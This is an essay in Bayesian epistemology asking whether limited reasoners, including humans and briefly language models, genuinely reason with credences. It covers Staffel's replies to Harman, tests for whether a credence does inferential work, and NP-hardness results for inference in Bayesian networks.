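# Whether degrees of belief can do real work in the reasoning of limited agents

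## Degrees of belief, Bayes' rule and limited reasoners

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly a person should believe things and how that strength should change with evidence. It represents strength of belief by a number from 0 to 1, called a degree of belief or a credence, and takes its rules from probability theory. A doctor might say there is a 70% chance that a patient has pneumonia, a forecaster might give a ceasefire a 70% chance, and a language model might write "about 70% likely" halfway through its working. In each case, the 70% may have helped produce the conclusion, or it may only describe a conclusion reached some other way. No reasoner with finite time and memory can follow the Bayesian rules exactly, so degrees of belief may be only a theorist's way of describing reasoning, not something reasoners themselves use.

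In *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, Staffel (2013) asked whether humans can use degrees of belief in their actual reasoning. Staffel observed that writers on Bayesianism do not address this question, while writers on reasoning deal almost exclusively with all-or-nothing belief. One possible explanation is that humans cannot reason with degrees of belief. Staffel found flaws in three arguments for this view, but that does not show that anyone does reason with degrees of belief.

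### Credence, outright belief and belief about a probability

To believe something outright is to take it to be true, with no degree attached, as most people believe that Paris is the capital of France. Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, explains why many philosophers want something finer, a degree of belief or credence. She believes both that she will go to the gym later today and that the sun will rise tomorrow, but her credence is around 0.8 in the first and above 0.999 in the second. A credence also differs from a belief about a probability, which is an outright belief whose content mentions a probability, such as the belief that there is a 70% chance of rain. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain is fairly confident that it will rain, while someone who believes that the chance of rain is 70% may be entirely convinced that this is the chance because she read it in the forecast.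 Some philosophers hold that every credence is really a belief about a probability, but that claim needs an argument.

Credences are hard to observe and are traditionally measured with bets. A person who will pay up to $0.80 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Some theorists took credences to be nothing more than such betting behaviour. Jackson cites a well-known counterexample by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in which a Zen monk is confident that the mountain across the valley is Everest but has no inclination to bet because he doesn't care about any outcome. In *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, Huber gives the example of Sophia, who will stake 5.20 euros against 4.80 on sunshine in Vienna but sensibly refuses to stake 520,000 against 480,000, though she is equally confident of sunshine in both cases. Huber concludes that bets measure credences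 but are not identical to them.

That conclusion matters for the question about reasoning because, if a credence were only a summary of someone's bets, it is hard to see how it could also be part of the reasoning that leads to them. Early writers often left it unclear whether credences were features of real people or parts of a model of an ideal agent. According to Jackson, many philosophers now treat them as mental states of ordinary people and accept that they may be vague, messy and irrational.

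### The axioms and the Dutch book argument

Let Cr(A) stand for a person's credence in the proposition A. The axioms of probability then require the following:

- Cr(A) is never below 0.
- If A is true in every possibility, Cr(A) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

It follows that Cr(A) and Cr(not-A) add up to 1. Credences that satisfy the axioms are coherent. This is a weaker condition than it sounds, because a person can be coherent and still be nearly certain of something absurd.

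The best-known reason to obey the axioms is the Dutch book argument. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of an agent with a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A. She will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if A is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if A is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and collects $100 whatever happens. An agent is exposed to a sure loss of this kind if and only if her betting prices break the axioms. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument to changes of credence over time. The argument's weak point is the premise that ties credences to bets, which the cases of the monk and Sophia have already weakened. Some philosophers therefore prefer an argument from accuracy, based on the result that for any set of credences that breaks the axioms, another set is closer to the truth in every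 possible case.

### Conditionalization and Bayes' rule

The axioms govern credences at a single moment, while conditionalization governs how they change. When a person learns E, and nothing stronger than E, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E, or Cr(H | E), which is Cr(H and E) divided by Cr(E). She drops her credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor so that they again sum to 1, which preserves their proportions. Lin points out that this is intuitive, because E is true in all the remaining possibilities and so E alone gives no reason to favour one over another.

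Bayes' theorem is a rearrangement of the same formula:

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E)

The awkward term is Cr(E), the credence that the evidence would turn up at all. It disappears if one writes the same equation for not-H and divides the first by the second:

Cr(H | E) / Cr(not-H | E) = (Cr(H) / Cr(not-H)) × (Cr(E | H) / Cr(E | not-H))

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis H after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false.

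Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.2 that a patient has an infection. A test comes back positive, and a positive result is four times as probable in an infected patient as in an uninfected one. The prior odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 4, or even odds, so the posterior credence (the credence after the evidence) is 0.5.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Suppose the test detects 80% of infections and gives a false alarm in 20% of uninfected patients. Of 100 patients like this one, 20 have the infection, and 16 of them test positive. Of the 80 uninfected patients, 16 also test positive. So half of the 32 positive results come from infected patients.

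### The martingale property

If a person updates by conditionalization, her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might have later, each weighted by how probable she now thinks it is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. It lets researchers examine changes of belief without knowing the right answer.

The doctor's test satisfies it. Before the result arrives, she expects a positive with probability 0.32, which would raise her credence that the patient is infected to 0.5. She expects a negative with probability 0.68, which would lower it to 1/17, or about 0.06, since only 4 of the 68 patients with negative results have the infection. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 1/17 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, which equals her credence before the test. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) derives the general result from the law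 of total probability, Cr(H) = Cr(H | E) × Cr(E) + Cr(H | not-E) × Cr(not-E).

The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a violation with the observations of Friedrich Spee, a confessor to women accused of witchcraft. Accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her and took that as proof too. If accusers know they will become more confident whatever she does, then either they should be more confident already or the evidence should not change their confidence.

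The property concerns averages, so a single step in the wrong direction is not a sign of error. Francetich and Kreps, in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, describe Alice, whose credence is 0.1 that a die is loaded to show a five one time in five instead of one in six. A five raises her credence to 2/17 (about 0.118) and any other face lowers it to 8/83 (about 0.096). If the die is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that the first throw moves her credence away from the truth. The property rules out drift that she could have predicted. Kevin Dorst argues in *polarization is not standard bayesian* that political opinions often do drift predictably, because people live in like-minded networks, and that standard Bayesian models cannot explain this.

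Forgetting can also make a person's present credence differ from the credence she expects to have later, even if she reasons well. In a case that Lin takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to choose a traveller's route. If she goes by the sea, they will alter her memory on arrival so that she seems to remember the mountains. She knows all this. The coin sends her through the mountains, and on the road she is certain of where she is. Yet she can foresee that on arrival her credence that she came through the mountains will fall from 1 to 0.5, because she would have the same memories either way. She never reasons badly. A predictable change of credence can therefore come from poor reasoning or from poor memory, and for real agents one has to find out which.

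### Reasoners with limits

A bounded reasoner is an agent with finite time, memory and computing steps. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to Gregory Wheeler's *Bounded Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational agent of economic theory with one whose information and computing power a real organism could have.

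Ideal Bayesian agents have credences that are exact to infinitely many digits and fit together perfectly, and they are certain of every logical truth. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the last requirement with an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simple facts of which the reader is already confident, so the rules of probability require the reader to be confident of it too, but almost nobody is. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, worried about a similar case, in which a person has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

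Reasoning can also change a limited agent's credences without new data. In 1915 Einstein worked out that his new theory of gravity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he rightly raised his credence in the theory. Conditionalization in its usual form can't account for that change, because it assumes an agent who sees every consequence of a theory at once and so has nothing left to work out.

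In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad proposes to hold fixed only the agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features that stay constant over time and across tasks, such as working memory capacity. An inflated opinion of one's own driving is not a limit in this sense, because the same architecture could have produced a more accurate one.

### A standard or a procedure

One can read a Bayesian norm as a standard for judging conclusions or as a procedure for reaching them. On the first reading, a credence of 0.5 after the positive test is right and 0.8 is wrong, however the doctor got there. On the second, the doctor should multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back to a credence. Lin's formulation of conditionalization favours the first reading. He writes that credences ought to change "as if you followed the procedure", and adds that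 other procedures could have the same effect.

Wheeler draws a comparison with arithmetic. Peano's axioms define what counts as a correct sum, but they don't describe how people add, and they would be poor advice for a child learning to add. Advice has to suit the learner's abilities, while the standard of correctness is the same for everyone. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar point about action. The rule that one should maximize expected utility (the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) determines which act to choose but doesn't specify the mental process that leads to it. A musician, for example, would ruin a performance by trying to calculate the value of each possible next note.

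The distinction bears on the most common objection to Bayesian norms, that "ought" implies "can" and nobody can comply with them. Some Bayesians reply that "ought" has two senses. It can be used to describe how things would ideally be, as in "there ought to be no war", or to tell a particular agent what to do now. Someone who has not noticed that her credences are incoherent may have no obligation to fix them now, even though it would be better if they were coherent. The difficulty of exact updating therefore counts heavily against Bayes' rule as a set of instructions, but the rule can still be a standard for judging which answers are better.

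Thorstad doubts this division of labour. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, and we don't keep a separate notion of rational action for people of unlimited strength, so he asks why we should keep a separate notion of rational thought for minds without limits. He leans towards the view that there is only one kind of rationality and that it depends on our limits. On that view, a doctor who used the best shortcut available to her and arrived at 0.6 was rational without qualification. But Thorstad also needs a standard for comparing shortcuts, and he allows that accuracy or even coherence might serve. His objection seems to settle who should be called irrational, but Bayes' rule can still be used to measure how far an answer is off.

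Meeting the standard shows little about the procedure a reasoner used, though. Three doctors might all give a patient a 0.5 probability of being infected. One multiplied the odds, another remembered that about half of many similar patients were infected, and the third had no idea and said fifty-fifty. Their answers are equally good, and we could begin to tell their procedures apart only by checking how each would have answered from a different prior. Economists who describe people "as if" they maximized utility openly accept that people may not actually do so. There are also procedures between exact calculation and a lucky guess, so a reasoner who cannot carry out Bayes' rule might still use degrees of belief in a simpler one.

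### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out some working, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Each new token depends on the text before it, so a "70%" in the trace can influence the conclusion, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee that it will, or that any influence will follow Bayes' rule.

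*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the martingale property to such reasoning, on the principle that the direction of a rational change of belief should be unpredictable. But the model is often closer to Einstein's situation than to the doctor's. Unless it can search or use another tool, it gets no new information from outside while it writes, so any change of belief in the trace must come from working things out.

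## What it takes for a degree of belief to do inferential work

Staffel defines reasoning as the mental activity of forming or revising attitudes on the basis of other attitudes. One of her examples is Waltraud, who wants as many as possible of her three best friends at her birthday party and has to choose between Friday and Saturday. She knows each friend is free on exactly one of the two days, but she isn't sure which. Her credence is 0.7 that Franz is free on Saturday, 0.7 that Kunz is free on Friday, and 0.6 that Hinz is free on Saturday. Her credences about Franz and Kunz cancel out, so she relies on the one about Hinz and picks Saturday.

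Adding up the credences gives the same answer. Waltraud should expect 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.6 friends on Saturday and 1.4 on Friday. If her credence that Hinz is free on Saturday fell to 0.4, the two totals would swap and she should choose Friday. She can use her credences without doing this sum, but the sum shows how her choice ought to depend on them.

### A working inferential role

A credence does inferential work if the reasoner uses it to reach a conclusion, and if changing it would change the conclusion in the way its content calls for. The conclusion can be another credence, an outright belief or, as in Waltraud's case, a decision. The condition about content excludes accidental effects. For example, a student who is 90% sure she will fail an exam may panic and write down the wrong formula. Her credence caused the mistake, but she didn't infer the formula from it, because the likelihood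 of failing is no reason to think the formula correct.

Some credences exist only in an observer's summary of behaviour. A neighbour who knows what Waltraud wants, and hears that she has chosen Saturday for her party, might conclude that she thinks more of her friends are free that day, and he would conclude the same if she had secretly picked the day by tossing a coin.

A credence can also be a by-product of a decision. Suppose Waltraud picks Saturday because she likes Saturdays and then, pleased with her choice, becomes fairly confident that Hinz can come. She does have this credence, but she formed it too late for it to affect her choice.

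Inference is harder to separate from the other ways a state can guide action. Fogal points out in *Reasons and Belief* that belief states guide attention, memory and feelings as well as reasoning. Someone who is only fairly confident that there is beer in the fridge will be only mildly surprised to find none. Her surprise depends on her degree of confidence, but she doesn't infer it. She does make an inference if she reasons that there may be no beer and the shop closes in ten minutes, so she had better go now, because she combines her confidence with other attitudes to reach a new one. The line is not sharp. If she checks the fridge before offering a guest a beer, she may be drawing a quick inference or following a habit, and we would have to see what she does in different circumstances to find out which.

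Credences also enter inferences differently from outright beliefs. Fogal describes a common view on which a person who fully believes something is disposed to rely on it as a premise, while degrees of confidence act as weights. Waltraud gives the possibility that Hinz is free on Saturday more weight than the alternative, without taking it for granted.

### Credences as interpretations of preferences

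In *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* (2022), an exchange of essays with Staffel, Roger Clarke traces the modern notion of credence to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, writing in the 1920s and 1930s. De Finetti measured credences by bets, while Ramsey proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can work out from them both her credences and how much she values each outcome. Neither identified credence with a feeling of confidence. Ramsey observed that we often have almost no feeling about the things we believe most strongly, because we take them for granted.

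On a view often called interpretivism, credences only summarize preferences and bets. If so, Waltraud's credence of 0.6 that Hinz is free on Saturday is only part of the best interpretation of her preferences and betting dispositions. That interpretation has to fit her preference for a Saturday party, so the credence can't also be a step by which she arrived at that preference. Similarly, a town's average October rainfall can't cause any of the rainy days it summarizes. Clarke, who treats credence as a technical concept introduced to generalize belief, allows that credences may be unable to serve as premises in reasoning.

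An interpretivist could answer that Waltraud was disposed to bet on Hinz before she thought about the party. That would let us predict her choice, but it wouldn't explain why the bets and the choice go together. A realist explains this by saying that both come from an internal state, her confidence that Hinz is free, which is the credence. Eriksson and Hájek describe a monk who has a credence but no inclination to bet, and they treat credence as a basic notion that we already grasp when we call ourselves "almost certain" or "fairly confident". Ramsey may have been closer to realism than the interpretivist is, since he called the degree of a belief one of its causal properties.

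Realism doesn't require people to have numbers in their minds or to feel their degrees of belief. Staffel uses numbers to model how confident people are, but says the numbers need not be present in their minds. Clarke is right to warn against confusing credence with felt confidence, but a realist can agree, because a state can vary in strength and affect a conclusion without being felt.

Staffel also cites a 2001 brain-imaging study by Lawrence Parsons and Daniel Osherson. They asked people to judge either whether an argument was deductively valid or whether its conclusion was highly likely given the premises, and found different patterns of brain activity in the two tasks. This suggests that people judge likelihood and validity by different processes. The finding doesn't show that people use credences as steps in judging likelihood, because the process might produce a degree of confidence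 only at the end.

The realist reply therefore shows that credences could be steps in reasoning, but not that they are. Waltraud's late confidence in Hinz was also a real mental state, yet it did no inferential work.

### Three arguments against reasoning with degrees of belief

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave two arguments against reasoning with degrees of belief. Staffel constructs a third from remarks by Paul Grice, John Broome and others.

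In his explicitness argument, Harman claims that only explicit attitudes can take part in reasoning and that degrees of belief are not explicit. An explicit attitude involves a mental representation with the same content. For example, someone with two siblings believes explicitly that she has two, but believes only implicitly that she doesn't have 12,546, because she would have to work that out. Staffel accepts that only explicit attitudes take part in reasoning, which she regards as true by definition because "explicit" here means directly available for mental processing.

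Staffel rejects Harman's claim that degrees of belief are not explicit. Harman held this because he thought the strength of a belief is just how hard it would be to give the belief up, which depends on how it is connected to other beliefs. One objection, which Staffel takes from Keith Frankish, is that this account leaves out middling credences. A spectator may have a credence of 0.5 that the horse Darwin's Pride will win without believing outright either that it will or that it won't, so she has no belief to give up.

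Her other objection concerns a jar of red and black marbles. You draw a marble from it two million times, putting it back each time. If 19 of the first 20 marbles are black, your credence that the last marble drawn will be black is 0.95. If 900,000 of the first million are black, it is 0.9. If the next 20 are all red, the proportion of black marbles falls to 19 in 40 in the first case and barely changes in the second. The higher credence is much easier to change, so strength of belief can't be the same thing as resistance to revision.

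These examples refute Harman's account of strength, and with it his reason for thinking that degrees of belief are implicit, but they don't prove that degrees of belief are explicit. Staffel says that the burden of proof is on Harman because it is so natural to describe Waltraud as using her credences. That seems fair against someone who claims that such reasoning is impossible. But if "explicit" means directly available for processing, we can't establish that credences are explicit without evidence that people can use them. The explicitness argument therefore gives us no independent reason to accept or reject the claim that people reason with credences.

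The complexity argument is that humans don't reason with degrees of belief, because doing so would require extensive use of conditionalization, which is too complicated for them. Staffel gives two replies to the claim that extensive conditionalization is required, either of which is enough to defeat the argument. People might use shortcuts that give good enough answers most of the time. And a lot of reasoning with credences, such as Waltraud's when she chooses a day, involves no new evidence, so there is nothing to conditionalize on.

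Staffel also disputes Harman's claim that conditionalization is too complicated, which he supported by counting the credences a person would have to store in advance. She answers that automatic, unconscious processes can handle far more data than working memory, and that people can generate conditional credences when they need them. In her example, a spectator has credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 that the horses Aristotle, Bacon, Confucius and Descartes, respectively, will win a race. When the spectator learns that Aristotle won't win, she divides each remaining credence by 0.6 and gets 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so she didn't need to store those figures in advance.

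Staffel's other racing example is less convincing as a case of reasoning from a credence. A Formula 1 fan has a credence of 0.8 that Jenson Button will finish second, hears that he must slow down to save fuel, and uses general knowledge about racing to lower her credence to 0.05. But she would probably have ended up near 0.05 if she had started at 0.6, so the old credence seems not to have affected the new one. In the horse race, the old credences do matter. If the spectator had begun with 0.4 for Bacon and 0.1 each for Confucius and Descartes, her new credence in Bacon would be two thirds. Staffel notes a reviewer's point that the fan may be forming her new credence directly, and replies that the fan is reasoning from general knowledge either way. That is true, but then the example shows only that a credence can be the conclusion of reasoning. The appeal to automatic processes is also incomplete,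 since a capacity to handle a lot of data may not be a capacity to handle degrees of belief.

The intentionality argument against this appeal to automatic processes is that genuine reasoning is active and intentional, automatic processing is neither, and so automatic processing of credences isn't genuine reasoning. Broome, for instance, rejects a "jogging model" of reasoning, in which a person calls some premises to mind and an automatic process produces the conclusion. He thinks most of such a process would not be the person's own doing.

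Staffel replies with an example. Waltraud's fiancé, Gottlob, is supposed to be on a business trip, but Franz tells you he saw Gottlob with another woman in a dingy restaurant out of town. You conclude at once that Gottlob is lying. You didn't intend to draw this inference, but it seems strange to deny that it was reasoning. If automatic inferences don't count, people hardly ever reason. Staffel also questions whether automatic processes must be unintentional, since people speak and drive intentionally but do much of both automatically, though she doesn't develop this reply.

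The Gottlob story is a good reply to the view that all reasoning is deliberate. Broome could still reserve the word "reasoning" for the deliberate kind, but that wouldn't settle whether credences help produce conclusions in the automatic kind. However, the reply doesn't explain how to tell automatic inference from other automatic events in the mind, such as a song bringing back a holiday. The conclusion about Gottlob seems to be an inference because it depends on the content of what Franz said. If Franz had said he saw Gottlob with two colleagues and a pile of contracts, you would have suspected nothing.

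### Four tests

The definition of a working inferential role suggests four tests:

1. When the credence changes and everything else stays the same, the conclusion changes.
2. The conclusion changes in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.
3. The same credence serves in new tasks, or in the same task with new stakes.
4. The reasoner has not already settled on the conclusion.

The change in the credence has to be large enough to matter. If Waltraud's credence in Hinz falls from 0.6 to 0.55, she should still choose Saturday, and her doing so wouldn't show that the credence played no part in her reasoning. The word "roughly" allows for shortcuts. With a prior of 0.2, the doctor in the earlier example should move to 0.5 after a positive test, and with a prior of 0.5 she should move to 0.8. If she reached 0.4 and 0.7 instead, she would be too cautious but still using her prior.

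The third test comes from research on perception. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) argues that near-ideal performance is only weak evidence that a person is doing Bayesian calculations, because a very different process can perform almost as well. For example, someone who gets feedback on every trial could learn a separate table of responses for each combination of prior and evidence, and would look like a Bayesian until a new combination came up. The paper proposes "transfer criteria", which test whether people can handle a new combination without further learning.

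Maloney and Zhang (2010) review a series of such experiments by Julia Trommershäuser and colleagues. People had 700 milliseconds to touch a small green circle on a screen, and practised for several hundred trials. The experimenters then added a penalty for hitting a red circle that partly overlapped the green one. To earn the most, each person had to aim away from the red circle by an amount that depended on how widely her own touches scattered. The participants' aim was close to the best possible and showed no sign of gradual improvement over the first few trials. They had apparently learned during practice how inaccurate they were, and could apply this to new stakes.

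The same review describes failures. People chose systematically poor aiming points when there were two penalty areas of different value. When they had to touch two targets in a row, they spent slightly more time on the first even if the second was worth five times as much. People may have the relevant state but be unable to do the harder calculation with it, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that they lack it.

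Missing information can also cause a failure. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, asked people to find a hidden octopus on a screen. The octopus came from one of two regions, one narrower than the other, and eight scattered dots roughly indicated its position. After three blocks of 300 trials, the researchers introduced a cloud of dots twice as spread out as any before. An ideal observer would immediately rely less on the dots and more on what she had learned about the region. In the narrower region, her weight on the dots would fall from about 0.47 to about 0.18. The participants did not rely significantly less on the new dots than on the medium-spread dots they had seen earlier. In a second experiment, the researchers told people that one region was more variable than the other. These participants did give the new dots less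 weight, though still far more than an ideal observer would.

These experiments concern where to point or click, and they don't establish whether the states behind such movements are credences. But they do show how to run the third test, and that its result can be a matter of degree.

The fourth test is about timing. If we could have predicted the conclusion just as well before the credence formed, the credence probably didn't help to produce it. A reasoner can settle on a conclusion early, form a credence to match, and then sincerely cite that credence as her reason. Asking her won't reveal this, but we might find out by changing the credence and seeing whether her conclusion changes.

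### Three hard cases

An insurance clerk glances at a claim, decides to refuse it, and then writes "70% likely to be fraudulent" because the form has a box for a percentage. If a colleague changed the figure to 30%, the clerk would still refuse the claim. The written figure fails the first and fourth tests. But the clerk may have been fairly confident of fraud before she decided, and that confidence may have led her to refuse. In that case her credence did inferential work, and the figure only reports it. The figure can still do inferential work for a supervisor who investigates every claim marked above 60%.

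A lookup table that matches Bayes' rule on every input can take two forms. In one, the table pairs situations directly with answers, so that a certain kind of patient with a certain test result gets 0.5. This table contains no prior credence, so there is nothing to change in the first test. Maloney and Mamassian had this kind of learner in mind.

The other kind of table has a row for each prior credence. A doctor who uses it looks up 0.2 and "positive" and reads off 0.5. If her prior were 0.5, she would look in a different row and find 0.8. Her credence passes the first two tests, and also the fourth if she hasn't made up her mind beforehand. The credence seems to be doing inferential work, just as someone who has memorized the multiplication tables still uses the 7 and the 8 when she answers 56. But if the laboratory introduces a better diagnostic test, with a likelihood ratio of 9, the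 table has no row for it, although Bayes' rule gives 0.69. Her credence therefore fails the third test outside the table's range. A table that covered every diagnostic test and every set of stakes would pass in practice, but would soon be too big for a bounded reasoner to store.

The last case is an agent who stores no number and instead draws examples from memory, as in the sampling models discussed later. Asked about a new patient, a doctor of this kind recalls ten similar ones, finds that two had the infection, and treats the risk as about 20%. She has no stored 0.2 to change, but she tends to recall infected patients about a fifth of the time. If an outbreak raised that to a half, she would take the risk more seriously. Her estimates are noisy, since ten recollections could easily include no infected patients or four, but on average they move in the right direction and by the right amount.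 She can also use the same memories to decide whether to order a test, start treatment or prepare more beds. Her tendency to recall infected patients passes all four tests as long as she consults it before she decides, so it can count as a credence.

The verdict changes if she recalls only one patient and treats the new patient the same way. She would then give antibiotics to about one patient in five, and over hundreds of patients her decisions would reflect the 20% risk. But she would do the same if the infection were deadly and the drug harmless, even though a 20% risk would then be a good reason to treat everyone.

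## The computational cost of exact Bayesian reasoning

The doctor in the earlier examples had one hypothesis and one test to consider. A real doctor must weigh dozens of symptoms, test results and possible causes, and the information she needs for exact updating grows very quickly as the list gets longer. Four symptoms that can occur in any combination give sixteen possibilities. Harman based his complexity argument on this growth. This growth doesn't occur in Staffel's horse race, because only one of the four horses can win and so there are only four possibilities.

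### Harman's count

To conditionalize on evidence, a person needs a credence that the hypothesis and the evidence are both true, and her separate credences in the two don't determine that credence. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.5 that a patient has an infection and 0.5 that he has a fever. Her credence that he has both could be anything from 0 to 0.5, so when she learns that he has a fever, her credence in the infection could end up anywhere from 0 to 1.

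Harman argued that someone who wants to be ready for many possible pieces of evidence must already have assigned probabilities to a hypothesis in conjunction with various combinations of that evidence. Harman called the result a "combinatorial explosion" (quoted in Millgram 1991, *Harman's Hardness Arguments*).

There are 2^n ways for n yes-or-no propositions to be true or false together. A person's credences in these combinations determine their credences in everything else. Because the credences must add up to 1, the last one follows from the others, so in general a person needs 2^n − 1 independent numbers. For 30 propositions, that is about 1.07 billion.

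A laptop can store a billion numbers, but an agent that stores a separate credence for every combination of truth values needs twice as many numbers for each proposition added. Fifty propositions, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls an absurdly small number for an agent to have views about, require over 1.1 quadrillion numbers. Three hundred require about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Millgram calls a problem hard in practice if a bigger computer would solve it, and hard in principle if even a computer the size of the universe would not. By that standard, storing all these credences is hard in principle.

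Harman concluded, as Feldman (1989) explains in a review of *Change in View*, that explicit belief is for the most part all-or-nothing.

### Networks of credences

The count assumes that any proposition might depend on the others in any way. In most cases, though, one belief bears on another only through a few intermediate ones. Millgram's beliefs about his corner grocery store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics, but only because he buys his newspaper there and the paper could be a forgery. Once he has decided how likely the paper is to be genuine, he can ignore the shop when he reasons about politics.

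Conditional independence reduces the number of probabilities an agent needs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a robot that is unsure whether it is warm outside, whether a window is open and whether there are people on the street. Warm weather makes an open window and people on the street more likely, so an open window is evidence that people are out. But if the robot already knows whether it is warm, the window is no further evidence about the street. The robot therefore needs five probabilities instead of seven: one for warm weather, two for the window (if it is warm and if it isn't) and two for the street.

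A Bayesian network represents such a structure as a diagram. Each proposition is a node, and arrows run to it from its parents, the propositions it directly depends on. The arrows never form a circle. Each node has a table with one credence for every combination of its parents' truth values. The credence of a complete combination is the product of the relevant entries, one from each table.

Suppose the robot's credence that the weather is warm is 0.5. Its credence that the window is open is 0.8 given warm weather and 0.2 otherwise, and its credence that people are on the street is 0.6 given warm weather and 0.1 otherwise. Its credence that the weather is warm, the window is open and people are on the street is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, and its overall credence that people are on the street is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35.

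Now the agent sees that the window is open, and it can update in two steps. First it works back from the window to the weather. An open window is four times as probable if it is warm as if it is not, so the odds on warm weather rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the credence rises to 0.8. Then it works forward from the weather to the street, where its credence becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. It never has to list all eight combinations. In larger networks, the same kind of update can pass from node to node. Millgram notes that if there is only one path between any two nodes, the update takes time proportional to the length of the longest path in the network.

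When there are many propositions, the network greatly reduces how many numbers are needed. A yes-or-no proposition with three yes-or-no parents needs 2^3 = 8 numbers, one for each combination of the parents' truth values. If each of the 30 propositions has at most three parents, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, compared with Harman's 1.07 billion.

The robot's credence about the weather also affects its credence that people are out. If its credence about the weather had started at 0.2, the open window would have raised it only to 0.5, and the credence that people are out would have ended at 0.35. A network is therefore a procedure for reasoning with degrees of belief, and it often takes little computation.

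### Hard networks

Exact inference in a Bayesian network can be hard even when the network is easy to store. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a quick method for solving it would give us a quick method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists, though nobody has proved this.

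Cooper showed how to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find truth values for A, B, C and so on that meet a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In the network, each basic proposition has a credence of 0.5. Each condition has a node that is true exactly when the condition is met, and the node's parents are the three propositions the condition mentions. A chain connects these nodes to a final node, which is true exactly when all the conditions are met. The credence in the final node equals the proportion of combinations of truth values that solve the puzzle. This credence is above zero if and only if there is a solution, so calculating it shows whether the puzzle is solvable.

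No node in this network has more than three parents, so the limit that cut the numbers needed for the 30 propositions to 240 doesn't guarantee that updating will be quick. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* covers a different task, finding the most probable combination of truth values given the evidence. That task remains NP-hard even if the size of the network grows only in proportion to the number of propositions.

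In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximating credences to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. The logic puzzle shows why. Suppose a quick method could estimate any credence, given any evidence, with an error of less than 0.5. It could then estimate the credence in A, given that all the puzzle's conditions are met. If the puzzle has a solution, an estimate above 0.5 means that the true credence is above 0, so A is true in at least one solution. An estimate of 0.5 or less means that the true credence is below 1, so A is false in at least one solution. Fixing A at that value and repeating the process for each remaining proposition would solve the puzzle, if it has a solution. A quick method with even this loose guarantee therefore probably doesn't exist.

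Psychologists who model thought as Bayesian inference often answer the objection that such inference is intractable by saying that the mind only approximates the calculations. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011), in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, reply that intractability proofs rule out this claim in general. The mind may well use approximate methods, including the sampling methods discussed later, but a theorist has to say which features of the problems people face make those methods work. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, goes further and argues that, on a reasonable understanding of approximation, it is a mistake to think the mind approximates Bayesian rationality.

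### What a worst-case result leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is usually assumed, no method is quick for every network, but one may still be quick for the networks a particular reasoner uses. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the hardness result applies when the network can have any shape and any of its nodes can be evidence, and that it does not apply to some classes of network.

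The best-known restriction is on treewidth, which measures how far a network departs from a simple tree. If two propositions are connected by more than one path, a reasoner who passes updates along each path separately may count the same evidence twice. Standard exact methods avoid this by grouping propositions into overlapping clusters that form a tree, and handling each cluster as a unit. Each proposition must appear in at least one cluster with all its parents. A cluster of k yes-or-no propositions has 2^k combinations of truth values, so the largest cluster largely determines how much computation is needed. The treewidth is the size of the largest cluster, minus one, in the grouping that keeps that cluster as small as possible.

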